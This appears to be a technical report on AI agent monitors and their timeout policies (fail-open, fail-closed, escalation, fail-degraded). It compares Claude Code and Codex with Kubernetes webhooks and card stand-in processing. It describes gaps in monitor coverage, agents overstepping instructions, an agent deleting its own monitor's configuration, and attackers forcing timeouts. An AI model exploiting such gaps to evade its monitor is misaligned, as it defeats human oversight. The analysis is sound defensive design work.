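This design shows how harmful actions can take longer to review than harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions but about 93% of those in which an agent had really overstepped its instructions. If another product used the same classifier with a fail-open timeout that expired between the two stages, average coverage would be over 91%, but the monitor would stop none of the harmful actions. This is because the first stage can only approve an action or pass it to the second.

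Claude Code denies actions that have no verdict. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now perform the check as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. Anthropic says Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed" if the check times out or the response ends before the result arrives. When Claude Code instead sends its own requests to the classifier, it also blocks the action if it can't read the answer.

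Anthropic doesn't specify how long the server's check may take. It says Claude Code generally retries temporary server failures up to ten times before reporting an error, but it's unclear whether that applies to these checks.

A hook can normally give the agent permission to retry a denied call, but Claude Code ignores this permission if the classifier gave no verdict. Codex, by contrast, sends its agent a message that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. During an outage, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. OpenAI doesn't describe such a limit for Codex.

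### When the user gets control back

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about further actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Claude Code escalates to the user here because the classifier blocked actions, not because it failed to respond.

Users can take over from a slow classifier by switching to Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. If a check is still pending, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode wouldn't have requested and asks the user instead. This is a form of escalate-on-timeout in which the user decides when to stop waiting.

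Some sessions have no user to ask. Developers can use the option "-p" to run Claude Code from a script, where it completes a task and returns the result without a conversation. In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, the agent instead keeps working without running the blocked action. This lets it do more of the task, but also gives an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions more chances to try one that the classifier fails to block.

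These runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and Claude Code denies any call that would need approval. The developer can approve calls in advance with rules or supply a program that answers approval requests. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that even with nearly all permission checks switched off, Claude Code denies the few calls that would still prompt a user.

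### What happens if nobody answers

Escalate-on-timeout requires an available person who has enough information to judge the action. After a block, Claude Code can usually name the rule the action broke, such as one against data theft. After a timeout, it has no finding to report, so the person must start from the command itself.

A request for a person's decision also needs a time limit, with its own rule for what happens if nobody answers. The system can allow the action, which is still failing open but after a longer delay, or deny it, which is failing closed. It can also keep waiting, which prevents the action from running but may leave the agent idle all night.

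Claude Code uses two of these endings when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, it asks the user in the terminal whether to allow the command and starts a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer in time, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered requests, it immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. An unattended session therefore waits at most six minutes for answers.

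Pressing any key stops the countdown, which gives the user time to read the command. But if the user then leaves, Claude Code waits indefinitely instead of for two minutes. It also waits indefinitely if the user has written a rule that it must always ask about the command. In "dontAsk" mode, Claude Code never waits and denies each request, as Anthropic describes for its Agent SDK.

The effect on safety follows from the earlier formula, in which q is the chance that later checks stop a harmful action whose monitor has timed out. For escalation:

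q = a × h + (1 − a) × d

Here, a is the chance that the person answers in time, h is the chance that a person who answers refuses a harmful action, and d is 1 if an unanswered request is denied and 0 if it is approved.

The next table applies this to the hypothetical monitor with a one-second limit, which stops 58% of harmful actions under fail-open. It sets h at 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers refused dangerous commands in an Anthropic experiment.

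| How often the person answers | Harmful actions stopped, no answer means deny | Harmful actions stopped, no answer means allow |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 63% | 63% |
| Half the time | 78% | 60% |
| Never | 94% | 58% |

If the system denies any request the person doesn't answer, it stops more harm when the person is absent than when they answer carelessly. But when the person is absent, it also blocks every legitimate action that the monitor was slow to review. Escalation is better than denying these actions outright only if the person approves the legitimate ones without also approving most of the harmful ones.

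### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | Missed 11% |
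| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic's fixes | Missed 7% |

The first three figures come from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. None of the figures measures how often the classifier gives no verdict.

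Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it.

A person could help with some of the 17% that the classifier misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what the request meant, so a short question could settle such cases.

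### How carefully people review requests

Users may not give that question any thought. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August that they approved 97%. It doesn't give the sample or the period for either figure. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

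The experiment tested attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

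The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. They also knew less than ordinary users do about which files matter and who else depends on them, knowledge that gives users an advantage over the classifier. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is so wide that users could be several times more careful than the testers and still catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier.

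Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

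Many users also avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, and Anthropic's figures suggest the habit is common outside AI companies too. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so the commands they cover still go to the classifier.

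### Whether rare requests get more attention

These results mostly concern people who see a stream of routine requests. Escalations after a timeout could be much rarer. If the monitor reviewed 100 actions a day and timed out on 1% of them, the user would see about one request a day, and might read it more carefully than they would read the fiftieth request in an afternoon.

The experiment gives this some support. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who tended to click through quickly, which would explain part of the drop.

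Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. But reviewing a plan is different from reviewing a permission request, and a user may reject a plan because its design is wrong, without having noticed any danger.

Neither comparison tests rare requests that appear because a monitor failed to answer. The closest evidence is the early-session figure. Testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that fewer requests help but aren't enough. Users might do better with a request that appears once a day and includes a notice that the safety check didn't finish, because they would know that nothing else had reviewed the command. Even if that tripled the share of dangerous commands they refused, from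 about 17% to 51%, they would still approve about half of the harmful actions that an automatic denial would have stopped.

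## Kubernetes admission checks: what fail-closed costs in practice

Companies had years of experience with fail-closed checks before they began to monitor AI agents. Much of it comes from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can send each change to the cluster to an outside service for approval, and by default it now rejects the change if the service doesn't respond. Several operators have described failures of such a service, and in some cases Kubernetes also rejected the changes that would have restarted it.

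### How an admission webhook works

Changes to a cluster go through the API server, a program that receives requests to do things like start an application or add more copies of it. People send some of these requests, and Kubernetes itself sends others, for example when a machine fails and its applications have to restart elsewhere.

An admission webhook is a service that the API server calls before it accepts a change. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server sends the webhook the user's name, the operation, and the old and new versions of the object. The reply needs only an identifier and a true-or-false field called "allowed", much like Copilot Studio's blockAction. Mutating webhooks run first and can edit the change, for example to add a default setting. Validating webhooks then approve or reject the result.

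Many companies install a ready-made rule checker, such as Kyverno or Gatekeeper, instead of writing their own webhooks. Gatekeeper is based on the Open Policy Agent (OPA) project. A typical rule might require every application to have a memory limit.

### The two settings and their defaults

Each webhook has a failure policy and a time limit. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records how the defaults changed between the beta version of the interface and the stable one, v1:

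| Setting | Permitted values | Beta default | Default in v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| failurePolicy | Ignore (fail-open) or Fail (fail-closed) | Ignore | Fail |
| timeoutSeconds | 1 to 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

The stable version arrived with Kubernetes 1.16, and Kubernetes 1.22, due in August 2021 (Kubernetes, 2021), removed the beta version. A configuration file that left out both settings produced a fail-open webhook under the beta version, but produces a fail-closed one if it is updated for v1 without adding them.

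The failure policy covers both timeouts and errors, so Kubernetes treats a service that hangs the same as one that crashes. GitHub Copilot's command hooks, by contrast, deny the action after a crash but let it proceed after a timeout. Kubernetes also counts rejections by cause, so operators can distinguish changes that broke a rule from changes the API server refused because a webhook failed to respond.

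The default settings can depend on the rule checker. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains that Gatekeeper sets Ignore and a three-second timeout, although Kubernetes defaults to Fail and 10 seconds.

### A rule checker that couldn't restart

In *Dealing with a Google Kubernetes Engine Cluster Outage*, Opletal describes how a staging cluster at the company Heureka stopped working. The cluster used machines of a type that Google replaces every 24 hours. Gatekeeper ran on the same machines, in several pods (running copies of an application).

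1. Google replaced the machines in such quick succession that at one point no Gatekeeper pod was running.
2. Kubernetes tried to start new Gatekeeper pods. Starting a pod is a change that needs Gatekeeper's approval, so the API server refused.
3. The API server also refused pods in kube-system, the part of the cluster reserved for Kubernetes' own components. Each new machine needs some of these pods before it can accept work.
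4. The new machines never became ready, so there was nowhere for Gatekeeper to run even if the API server had approved it.

Heureka's engineers noticed the outage quickly but assumed the fault was outside their own setup. Google's engineers took more than two weeks to trace it to Gatekeeper. Opletal doesn't describe the repair. One of his lessons is that a team should be able to delete and rebuild a whole cluster.

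The engineers had tried to prevent this by switching off Gatekeeper's rules for kube-system and for Gatekeeper's own namespace (a namespace is a named section of a cluster). But the API server still called Gatekeeper about changes there, and Gatekeeper had to be running to reply that no rule applied. To remove the dependency, they would have had to configure the API server not to call Gatekeeper for those namespaces.

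### A stalled upgrade

Venafi, a security company, published a similar account from its Jetstack engineers. They were upgrading a development cluster on Google's Kubernetes service, which replaced the machines running the API server one at a time. The first replacement worked. The second had to update a small record in kube-system as it started, but the request timed out because the OPA webhook wasn't responding. Without that update, the machine couldn't pass its health check, so it kept crashing and restarting.

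The API server was now only intermittently available, and the machines running the applications couldn't report that they were healthy. Google's automatic repair treated them as broken and kept destroying and recreating them. Every team using the cluster lost service.

With help from Google's support staff, the engineers identified the webhook and deleted its configuration, which restored the cluster. Venafi does not say how long the incident lasted, but the upgrade had already exceeded its 20-minute limit when the engineers noticed a problem. They later wrote that an alert on the API server's response times might have warned them earlier, because the webhook had probably slowed every change since they installed it.

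### Shorter outages, and what the accounts leave out

The UK Ministry of Justice runs a shared cluster for its software teams. In September 2020, teams couldn't create new ingress rules, which direct web traffic to an application, because the API server didn't trust a webhook's security certificate. The Ministry of Justice (2020) wrote that by enabling the webhook it had "created a single point of failure". A similar certificate error blocked new rules the following June. Staff fixed the second error in 31 minutes and closed the incident after 43 (Ministry of Justice, *Incident on 2021-06-09*, 2021).

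These failures were errors, not slow answers, so a longer time limit wouldn't have helped. Nor would it have helped at Heureka, where no copy of the checker was running. Only Jetstack's outage involved a timeout, so the outages described so far are better evidence of the effects of a missing checker than of a slow one.

Incident reports also can't show whether Fail does more harm than Ignore. Engineers write reports when a cluster stops working, but they may not notice when Ignore lets a forbidden change through.

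### How to break the circular dependency

Heureka's cluster was stuck in a loop because the checker couldn't start without its own approval. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* (Noble, 2022) describes a less obvious loop. To save money, a company shut down all of a test cluster's application machines every evening. A scheduled job, which could run on the remaining machines, started them again in the morning. Then someone installed an application with a fail-closed webhook. The next morning, the API server had to call that webhook before it could start the job, but the webhook had run on one of the machines that were now off, so the machines stayed off.

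An administrator can break such a loop by deleting the failed webhook's configuration, as Jetstack's engineers did. This works because the API server never sends changes to webhook configurations to webhooks for approval. Open Policy Agent recommends this as the emergency procedure, but warns that some companies run software that automatically restores a deleted configuration.

Deleting the configuration is quick once someone knows the webhook is responsible. Most of the delay at Heureka came from diagnosis, and a team that practises the procedure in advance could avoid much of that delay. Google Cloud says its service now flags webhooks that are unavailable or that could block critical parts of the cluster.

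Letting operators delete a rule in an emergency also weakens the check. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design proposal, notes that anyone with sufficient permissions can delete an important security rule, by accident or on purpose. It proposes that operators store some rules in files on the API server's machine. These rules would apply as soon as the server starts, and nobody could remove them through the API. They couldn't depend on services inside the cluster, since that would recreate the loop.

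### Exempting what recovery needs

The most direct remedy is to exempt the components that must start before the checker can. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends excluding kube-system and the webhook's own namespace from the webhook's checks. Since version 1.37, the API server also no longer calls webhooks by default for the requests it uses to check identities and permissions, because a failed webhook could lock everyone out of the cluster.

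Operators can't easily tell when the list of exemptions is complete. Open Policy Agent cites the example of a ConfigMap, a settings record that looks ordinary but that some Kubernetes components use to select a leader. The record that stalled Jetstack's upgrade was also a ConfigMap.

Exemptions can also disappear. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-02-25* (2020) describes an upgrade during which kube-system lost the label that exempted it from OPA's rules. The first new control machine worked, but every later one started without some of the pods it needed, because OPA was working normally and applied its rules to those pods. The cluster ran on a single control machine during the incident, which lasted from 07:32 to 17:07. A failure policy of Ignore wouldn't have helped, because the webhook did answer.

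The check is in effect permanently fail-open for an exempt component. Someone who can create pods in kube-system can avoid the rules even when the webhook is healthy. If exemptions depend on labels that ordinary users can set, those users can exempt themselves.

### Checking fewer changes

An operator can also make fewer changes depend on the webhook. After the outage, Jetstack's engineers limited their webhook to the two kinds of object their rules covered, in the namespaces that developers could use.

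Kubernetes' *KEP-3716* (2023) introduced match conditions, short expressions that the API server evaluates to decide whether to call a webhook. Its example is a webhook that queries an outside system to check who may use a network drive. With a match condition, the API server calls the webhook only for pods that use such a drive, so an outage no longer affects other pods. Codex's sandbox similarly reduces the number of actions that need a reviewer.

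Match conditions can also let specially authorised users skip a webhook during an emergency. Unlike deleting the configuration, this keeps the check in force for everyone else.

### Running several copies

Kubernetes also advises operators to run several copies of a webhook. If one copy is unavailable 1% of the time, it is down for more than three and a half days a year. If two such copies failed independently, they would both be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year.

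But copies often fail together. In one of Noble's incidents, a company ran two copies of Kyverno on different machines, but both machines happened to be in the same failure domain (a part of the data centre network or power supply), which failed. The API server then blocked replacements from starting. Kyverno was designed to remove its own webhook configuration when its last copy shut down, but the sudden failure probably prevented this.

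An upgrade can cause the same problem in stages. Noble describes one that replaced a quarter of a cluster's machines at a time. The first new machines couldn't start any pods because webhook calls were failing. But Amazon's cloud service reported the machines as running, so the upgrade continued until the whole cluster was down.

### Moving simple rules into the API server

Kubernetes (2022) warned that a webhook timeout can make the cluster's control plane unavailable. The warning appeared in its announcement of ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which lets the API server check simple rules itself. The feature has been stable since version 1.30, and Kubernetes now recommends it over webhooks where possible.

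Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives an example rule that limits an application to five copies:

object.spec.replicas <= 5

The API server already has the number, so it doesn't have to wait on the network or rely on a separate program to be running. The rule still has a failure policy, which defaults to Fail, but the policy now covers mistakes in the rule or its settings. The API server checks rules for many such mistakes in advance and limits how much computing each rule may use.

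Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the design proposal for the feature, argues that webhooks force operators to choose between a less reliable cluster and weaker enforcement. It calls fail-closed "far safer" for rules that run inside the API server. The argument is convincing for rules like the one above. But these rules can't contact an outside system, so they can't scan an application for malware or query a language model.

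The Kubernetes documentation suggests splitting a webhook that both edits and checks changes into a mutating webhook that fails open and a separate validating check that the final result follows the rules. If the mutating webhook is down, changes that already comply still go through. The same split could suit an agent monitor that removes sensitive data from emails. If the remover failed, a simple local check could still block any email that contained an account number.

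### Short timeouts and the Ignore setting

The Kubernetes documentation recommends short timeouts because the API server may have to wait for a webhook on every change. It says webhooks should normally respond within milliseconds. The effect of a short timeout depends on whether the webhook service is down or only slow.

If the service is down, a shorter limit only brings the same outcome sooner. Under Ignore, the change goes ahead unchecked, and under Fail, it is refused. If the service is only slow, a shorter limit reduces coverage, as it does for an agent monitor. But a check that takes a few milliseconds loses almost no coverage at a limit of one or two seconds, so the advice to shorten the limit has little downside in Kubernetes.

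A long timeout can make Ignore ineffective. *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations*, a guide from the cloud company SysEleven, recommends a shorter timeout for webhooks set to Ignore. It notes that the software most programs use to contact the API server times out after 30 seconds by default, the same as the old default for webhooks. The program may then drop its request before the API server can apply the fail-open rule. Even with the current default of 10 seconds, three mutating webhooks that hang would use up the 30 seconds, because they run one after another.

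This may explain Jetstack's outage. Venafi doesn't report the webhook's failure policy, but if the engineers kept the beta defaults, the webhook was set to fail open but still stalled the upgrade.

A checker can also set its own time limit. Kubewarden, another rule checker, stops evaluating a rule after two seconds by default, according to SUSE. That leaves it time to answer before the API server's default limit. A Copilot Studio provider could set a similar internal deadline.

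### What carries over to AI agents

An agent monitor can fail in the same ways as a webhook. Its certificate can expire, or all its copies can stop at once. Heureka's mistake is also easy to repeat, because a hook that immediately approves harmless actions still has to be running to approve them. If a fail-closed hook crashes, those actions are blocked too. To avoid this, the agent's software has to recognise harmless actions without calling the hook.

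A circular dependency is less likely, because most monitors don't need the agent's help to start. One could still arise if a company used a coding agent to repair the monitor's server and every repair command needed the monitor's approval. An engineer could then make the repair by hand. Companies would need to keep any emergency switch out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could delete its monitor's configuration could remove the check whenever the monitor blocked a task.

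Refusals by an agent monitor would probably also do less damage than the Kubernetes outages suggest. A fail-closed webhook can stop the cluster from maintaining itself, which affects every application on it, while a fail-closed agent monitor normally stops only the agents it reviews.

The biggest difference between Kubernetes admission checks and language-model reviewers is speed. Fixed rules take a short and predictable time, which Kubernetes can limit in advance. Language-model reviewers are slower and their response times vary far more, so a one-second limit that barely affects a Kubernetes webhook could remove much of the reviewers' coverage. Running more copies of a reviewer would shorten the queue but wouldn't make each review faster.

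Kubernetes operators have had this problem with slower checks. Red Hat's security product scans the software in a new application before allowing the application to start. Long scans and heavy load were causing timeouts, so a Red Hat employee proposed a 28-second timeout, close to the 30-second maximum, in *For GKE, *KS and vanilla Kubernetes clusters, default the admission controller webhook*. Red Hat later closed the proposal as obsolete. A language model reviewer with the same problem would also have little room for a longer limit.

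Failing open is also easier to correct in Kubernetes than in an AI action monitor, because an audit can find a forbidden setting afterward but can't undo an email that an agent sent while its monitor was down. Gatekeeper audits the cluster and reports forbidden settings that got in while its webhook was down. An administrator can then remove them, though someone may have exploited a dangerous setting in the meantime.

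## Card payments: a simpler check decides when the bank is silent

Kubernetes either accepts or refuses a change when a webhook doesn't answer. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have long had a third option. If the bank that issued a card doesn't respond in time, the network uses a simpler set of rules to approve or decline the payment itself. This fail-degraded policy, which the industry calls stand-in processing, is as old as Visa's network, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

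### What happens while the customer waits

When a customer pays by card, the terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it to the card network. The network forwards it to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the account, approves or declines the payment, and sends its answer back the same way. *Responsibility*, a guide from NCHL, a company that routes payments between banks, describes this cycle and gives the issuing bank a fixed time to reply.

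Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if the issuing bank doesn't respond within its time limit, the payment goes to stand-in processing or to another provider the bank has chosen. The shop's bank must wait a minimum time for an answer, which should give the fallback time to work. In Kubernetes, by contrast, a program may give up on its request before the fail-open rule takes effect.

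Visa also uses stand-in processing during planned maintenance. The decision takes milliseconds, according to Nilson Report, so the customer may never know that the bank was offline.

Visa (2024) no longer lets a bank escalate to a person by answering with a "referral", which asked the shop to phone for a decision. If a bank sends a referral anyway, the network decides according to that bank's stand-in settings.

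Stand-in processing can't help if the terminal can't reach the network. The card's chip can approve some payments offline, up to a limit. If the chip can't approve the payment and the terminal can't get an answer online, Mastercard requires a decline, so the last step is fail-closed.

### Limits the bank sets beforehand

The issuing bank chooses its stand-in settings before anything fails, and these can include the number of payments to allow. *System and method for stand-in processing* (Sharma and Wadhwa, 2020), a Mastercard patent, describes rules that depend on how the terminal read the card. A bank could then accept a chip payment but refuse one where someone typed in the card number. The patent doesn't show that Mastercard uses this design.

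Mastercard also sets cumulative daily limits on payments in stand-in processing. It requires technical checks that the card is genuine, such as verifying a code that the chip generates for the payment. Checking the customer's PIN is optional.

These checks can't show whether the account has enough money. That is a serious gap because most ordinary declines result from factors such as a low balance or a spending limit, according to *Smarter STIP*, Visa's article about its newer stand-in system.

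Some payments never get stand-in approval. A bank can have Mastercard decline all requests for inactive ranges of card numbers or where regulations rule out stand-in processing. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range, it can decline some or all of that range's stand-in requests.

However, with a few old exceptions, Mastercard requires banks to use stand-in processing and to set their limits at or above its defaults, so a bank can't make the fallback stricter than the default.

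### Who bears the loss

The issuing bank is liable for every payment that Mastercard approves when the bank doesn't respond, whether or not the network checked a PIN. Mastercard's rules for the European Economic Area, the UK and Gibraltar add the condition that the network must have applied the stand-in settings correctly (Mastercard, 2024). If the network ignored a bank's €500 limit and approved a €900 payment, the bank would have grounds to contest the loss.

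Visa more generally requires the issuing bank to pay the shop's bank for any transaction with a valid card. It also has procedures for disputing fraudulent payments, so the issuing bank may recover some losses.

This gives the bank a financial reason to keep its systems running. That incentive is weaker in Copilot Studio, where neither the security provider nor Microsoft bears most of the harm from a late verdict.

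The card arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because the network sets the minimum limits and benefits when payments go through, while the bank bears the loss. Nilson Report writes that stand-in processing exists to protect the reputation of both the bank and the card brand.

### How the bank catches up afterwards

The response to each payment can include a code that identifies who made the decision. *Stand-in Details*, documentation from the payment technology company Fiserv, lists separate Mastercard codes for the stand-in system and for a bank's alternate connection. Visa has a code for stand-in decisions that follow a timeout.

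The issuing bank receives a second message about each completed purchase when the shop's bank asks for the money. Mastercard gives the shop's bank seven days to send this message for a final authorisation. The issuing bank can match it to the earlier approval, so it learns of the purchase even if it was offline when the customer paid.

When an approval never reaches the shop, Visa requires the shop's bank to send a reversal, which cancels the payment. Under Mastercard's rules, the issuing bank must release the customer's money within 60 minutes of matching a reversal to the original request.

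### Visa's model of what the bank would have done

Fixed stand-in rules treat all cards with the same opening digits alike, regardless of each customer's history, and Visa writes that banks tend to make the rules too cautious. Stand-in processing approved 67% of payments, compared with 93% when banks decided for themselves. Visa counts about 101 million payments a year that arrive during outages. When a large Canadian payment processor went offline for eight hours in February 2019, stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments, so the fallback was in effect fail-closed.

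In October 2020, Visa launched Smarter STIP, a model that predicts whether the bank would have approved a payment. Visa trained it on six months of ordinary payments, because there were too few stand-in payments and no reliable record of what the bank would have decided about them. The model processes each account's past payments as a sequence. It also has to predict refusals for reasons other than fraud, such as a low balance.

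Visa (2020) reported that the model matched banks' decisions 95% of the time on average. The figure comes from Visa's own offline simulation on payments from the last quarter of 2019. Visa claimed "over 95%" in a later article and was still advertising "up to 95%" on its product page in 2025.

Matching the banks' decisions 95% of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because if banks approve 93% of payments, a system that approved everything would match them 93% of the time. It is more useful to know how many of the model's mistakes are wrong approvals and how many are wrong declines. In a six-month test of the US model, Visa found that the model's approval rate differed from the banks' by no more than 1% on average. If the rates were equal, the 5% of decisions that didn't match would split evenly between the two kinds of mistake.

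The table applies these figures to 1,000 payments made during an outage. These payments are assumed to resemble ordinary ones, so the bank would have approved 930 of them.

| Policy during the outage | Approved, but the bank would have declined | Declined, but the bank would have approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 70 | 0 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 930 |
| Fixed rules that approve 67% | 0–70 | 260–330 |
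| Visa's model | About 25 | About 25 |

On these assumptions, the model is far less disruptive than the fixed rules, but it still approves more than a third of the payments the bank would have refused.

Visa's evidence from real outages concerns approvals. During an outage at the Swiss bank UBS, approval rates rose by more than 30% for payments without the card present and by 20% for those in person. Visa also advertised up to 50% fewer declines, based on one US bank. More approvals are good for customers, but a system that approved everything would score even higher. To judge the model, a bank would also need to know how much money it lost on the payments the model approved, and Visa's article and press release don't include that.

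A company could similarly train a small model to imitate its agent monitor, but a high match rate would be even less informative. In OpenAI's illustrative example, the Codex reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, so a fallback that approved everything would have matched it 99% of the time without blocking any requests.

### Requirements for a fail-degraded policy

The card networks' experience suggests four requirements:

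1. The fallback must not depend on the service that failed. Stand-in processing runs on the network's systems, with settings the bank has already supplied. A backup model from the same provider as an agent's main reviewer could go down in the same outage.
2. The party that would bear the loss should set the limits in advance. Nobody then has to decide during an outage how much risk to accept. Card networks only partly meet this requirement, because they don't let banks go below the default limits.
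3. The policy needs a cap on total exposure as well as a limit on each action. With only a €100 limit per payment, a thief could make 50 purchases in an afternoon and spend €5,000. A daily cap of €300 would stop the thief after three. The cap also limits what an attacker can gain by deliberately making the main check time out.
4. Someone must review the fallback's decisions afterwards. This requires a record of which check decided each action, and a way to correct mistakes.

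### Fallback rules for an agent

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department is processing an invoice. A language model normally reviews each of the agent's actions, but today the reviewer times out. The agent's software then checks the action against a short list of local rules, which takes almost no time.

| Proposed action | During the outage | When the reviewer returns |
|---|---|---|
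| Read the invoice | Runs | The reviewer checks it |
| Correct the supplier's postal address | Runs, and the software saves the old version | The reviewer checks it, and the software restores the old address if necessary |
| Pay the supplier €4,000 | Waits | The reviewer decides |
| Delete a duplicate supplier record | Waits | The reviewer decides |

The company could limit the agent to 20 edits per outage and make any further edits wait too. The company should choose that number itself, because it would have to repair the records.

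The rules need a careful definition of "reversible". If the agent changed the supplier's bank account number, the software could restore the old one, but any scheduled payment that went out first would go to the wrong account. An edit is safe to allow only if it can't cause anything irreversible before the review.

The local rules should also define "read" carefully. Opening an invoice on the company's own system sends nothing out, but an agent requesting a web page could put confidential data in the address. The rules should therefore hold any request to an outside server, along with emails.

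Held actions can also become outdated. If the reviewer returns after two hours, an employee may already have paid the invoice, so approving the agent's request could pay it twice. Each held action should therefore have an expiry time. Some card approvals expire for a similar reason. Mastercard normally voids a preauthorisation on its Maestro debit cards if the final amount doesn't arrive within 20 minutes.

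The later review takes time too. In the earlier queue example, agents sent three requests a second to a monitor that could handle five. If they kept up that pace during a one-hour outage, 10,800 actions would be waiting when the monitor returned. The monitor could clear two of these a second while keeping up with new requests, so the backlog would take 90 minutes. It should review new requests first, or the backlog would cause another round of timeouts.

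Claude Code and Codex already have part of this design, since their local rules allow many reads and edits without a review. But those rules stay the same when the reviewer isn't working. A full fail-degraded policy would then use local rules for some of the reviewer's usual decisions.

### When the fallback becomes the usual reviewer

A fallback is usually less accurate than the check it replaces. This matters little if the company seldom uses the fallback, but a short timeout can send most actions to it. In the earlier lognormal example, a half-second limit would leave 78% of actions to the local rules. Staff might not notice, because every action would still get a decision.

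Card networks discourage this by treating frequent failures as a breach of their rules. In Europe, Mastercard considers a bank's performance substandard if, in two months out of any six, more than 1% of its payments fail because the bank is offline, times out or malfunctions. Its general rules set a 2% limit over two consecutive months for Maestro purchases and cash machine withdrawals. Mastercard can charge a bank $15,000 for each of the first two violations and $20,000 for later ones, which is a small sum for a large bank.

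Mastercard's general rule counts payments that end in a decline because the bank was unavailable or slow. On that wording, a payment that stand-in processing approves doesn't count, so a fallback that approves most payments could hide how often the bank is slow. A company with an agent monitor should count every action the fallback decides, including approvals, and set an alert for when these pass a set share of all actions, such as 1%.

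An attacker may also try to trigger the fallback deliberately. When a terminal can't read a card's chip, it may read the magnetic stripe instead, which is easier to copy. Unless banks decline these payments, a criminal could put a copied stripe on a card with a broken chip and get the weaker check every time. Mastercard requires banks in several regions to decline them if the shop is also in one of those regions, and Visa has similar rules for Canada and Latin America. Holding an agent's payments and deletions during a timeout gives the same protection.

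## The four policies compared on one workload

A company can choose a different timeout policy for each kind of agent action, just as card networks set different limits for different payments. The choice depends on how much damage a harmful action would do, how much trouble a needless refusal would cause, and how many timed-out actions are harmful.

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 of an agent's actions a day and 2% of the reviews time out, which makes 20 timeouts a day. All the figures for this workload are invented.

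### The expected cost of one timeout

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given that its review has timed out. H is the loss if a harmful action runs. B is the loss from refusing a harmless action, such as the time an employee spends doing it by hand.

| Policy | Expected cost per timeout |
|---|---|
| Fail-open | pH |
| Fail-closed | (1 − p)B |
| Fail-degraded | pmH + (1 − p)fB |
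| Escalate-on-timeout | c + p(1 − h)H + (1 − p)eB |

Under fail-degraded, m is the share of harmful actions the fallback misses, and f is the share of harmless ones it refuses. Under escalation, c is the cost of the person's time and the agent's wait. The person refuses a harmful action with probability h and a harmless one with probability e. The formula assumes somebody answers.

Fail-open and fail-closed cost the same when pH = (1 − p)B, which gives the break-even:

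H/B = (1 − p)/p

At p = 0.001, the ratio is 999. The workload produces 1,000 timeouts in 50 days, and on average one of those actions is harmful. Fail-open lets it run. Fail-closed stops it but also refuses 999 harmless actions, so it's the better policy only if the harm would be worse than 999 needless refusals. The monitor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, because neither policy uses the missing verdict.

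A fallback has a lower expected loss than fail-open when H/B is above (1 − p)f / (p(1 − m)), and a lower expected loss than fail-closed when H/B is below (1 − p)(1 − f) / (pm). It is better than both when H/B is between these limits. If the fallback misses 40% of harmful actions (m = 0.4) and refuses 10% of harmless ones (f = 0.1), the limits at p = 0.001 are about 170 and 2,250.

### Four kinds of action

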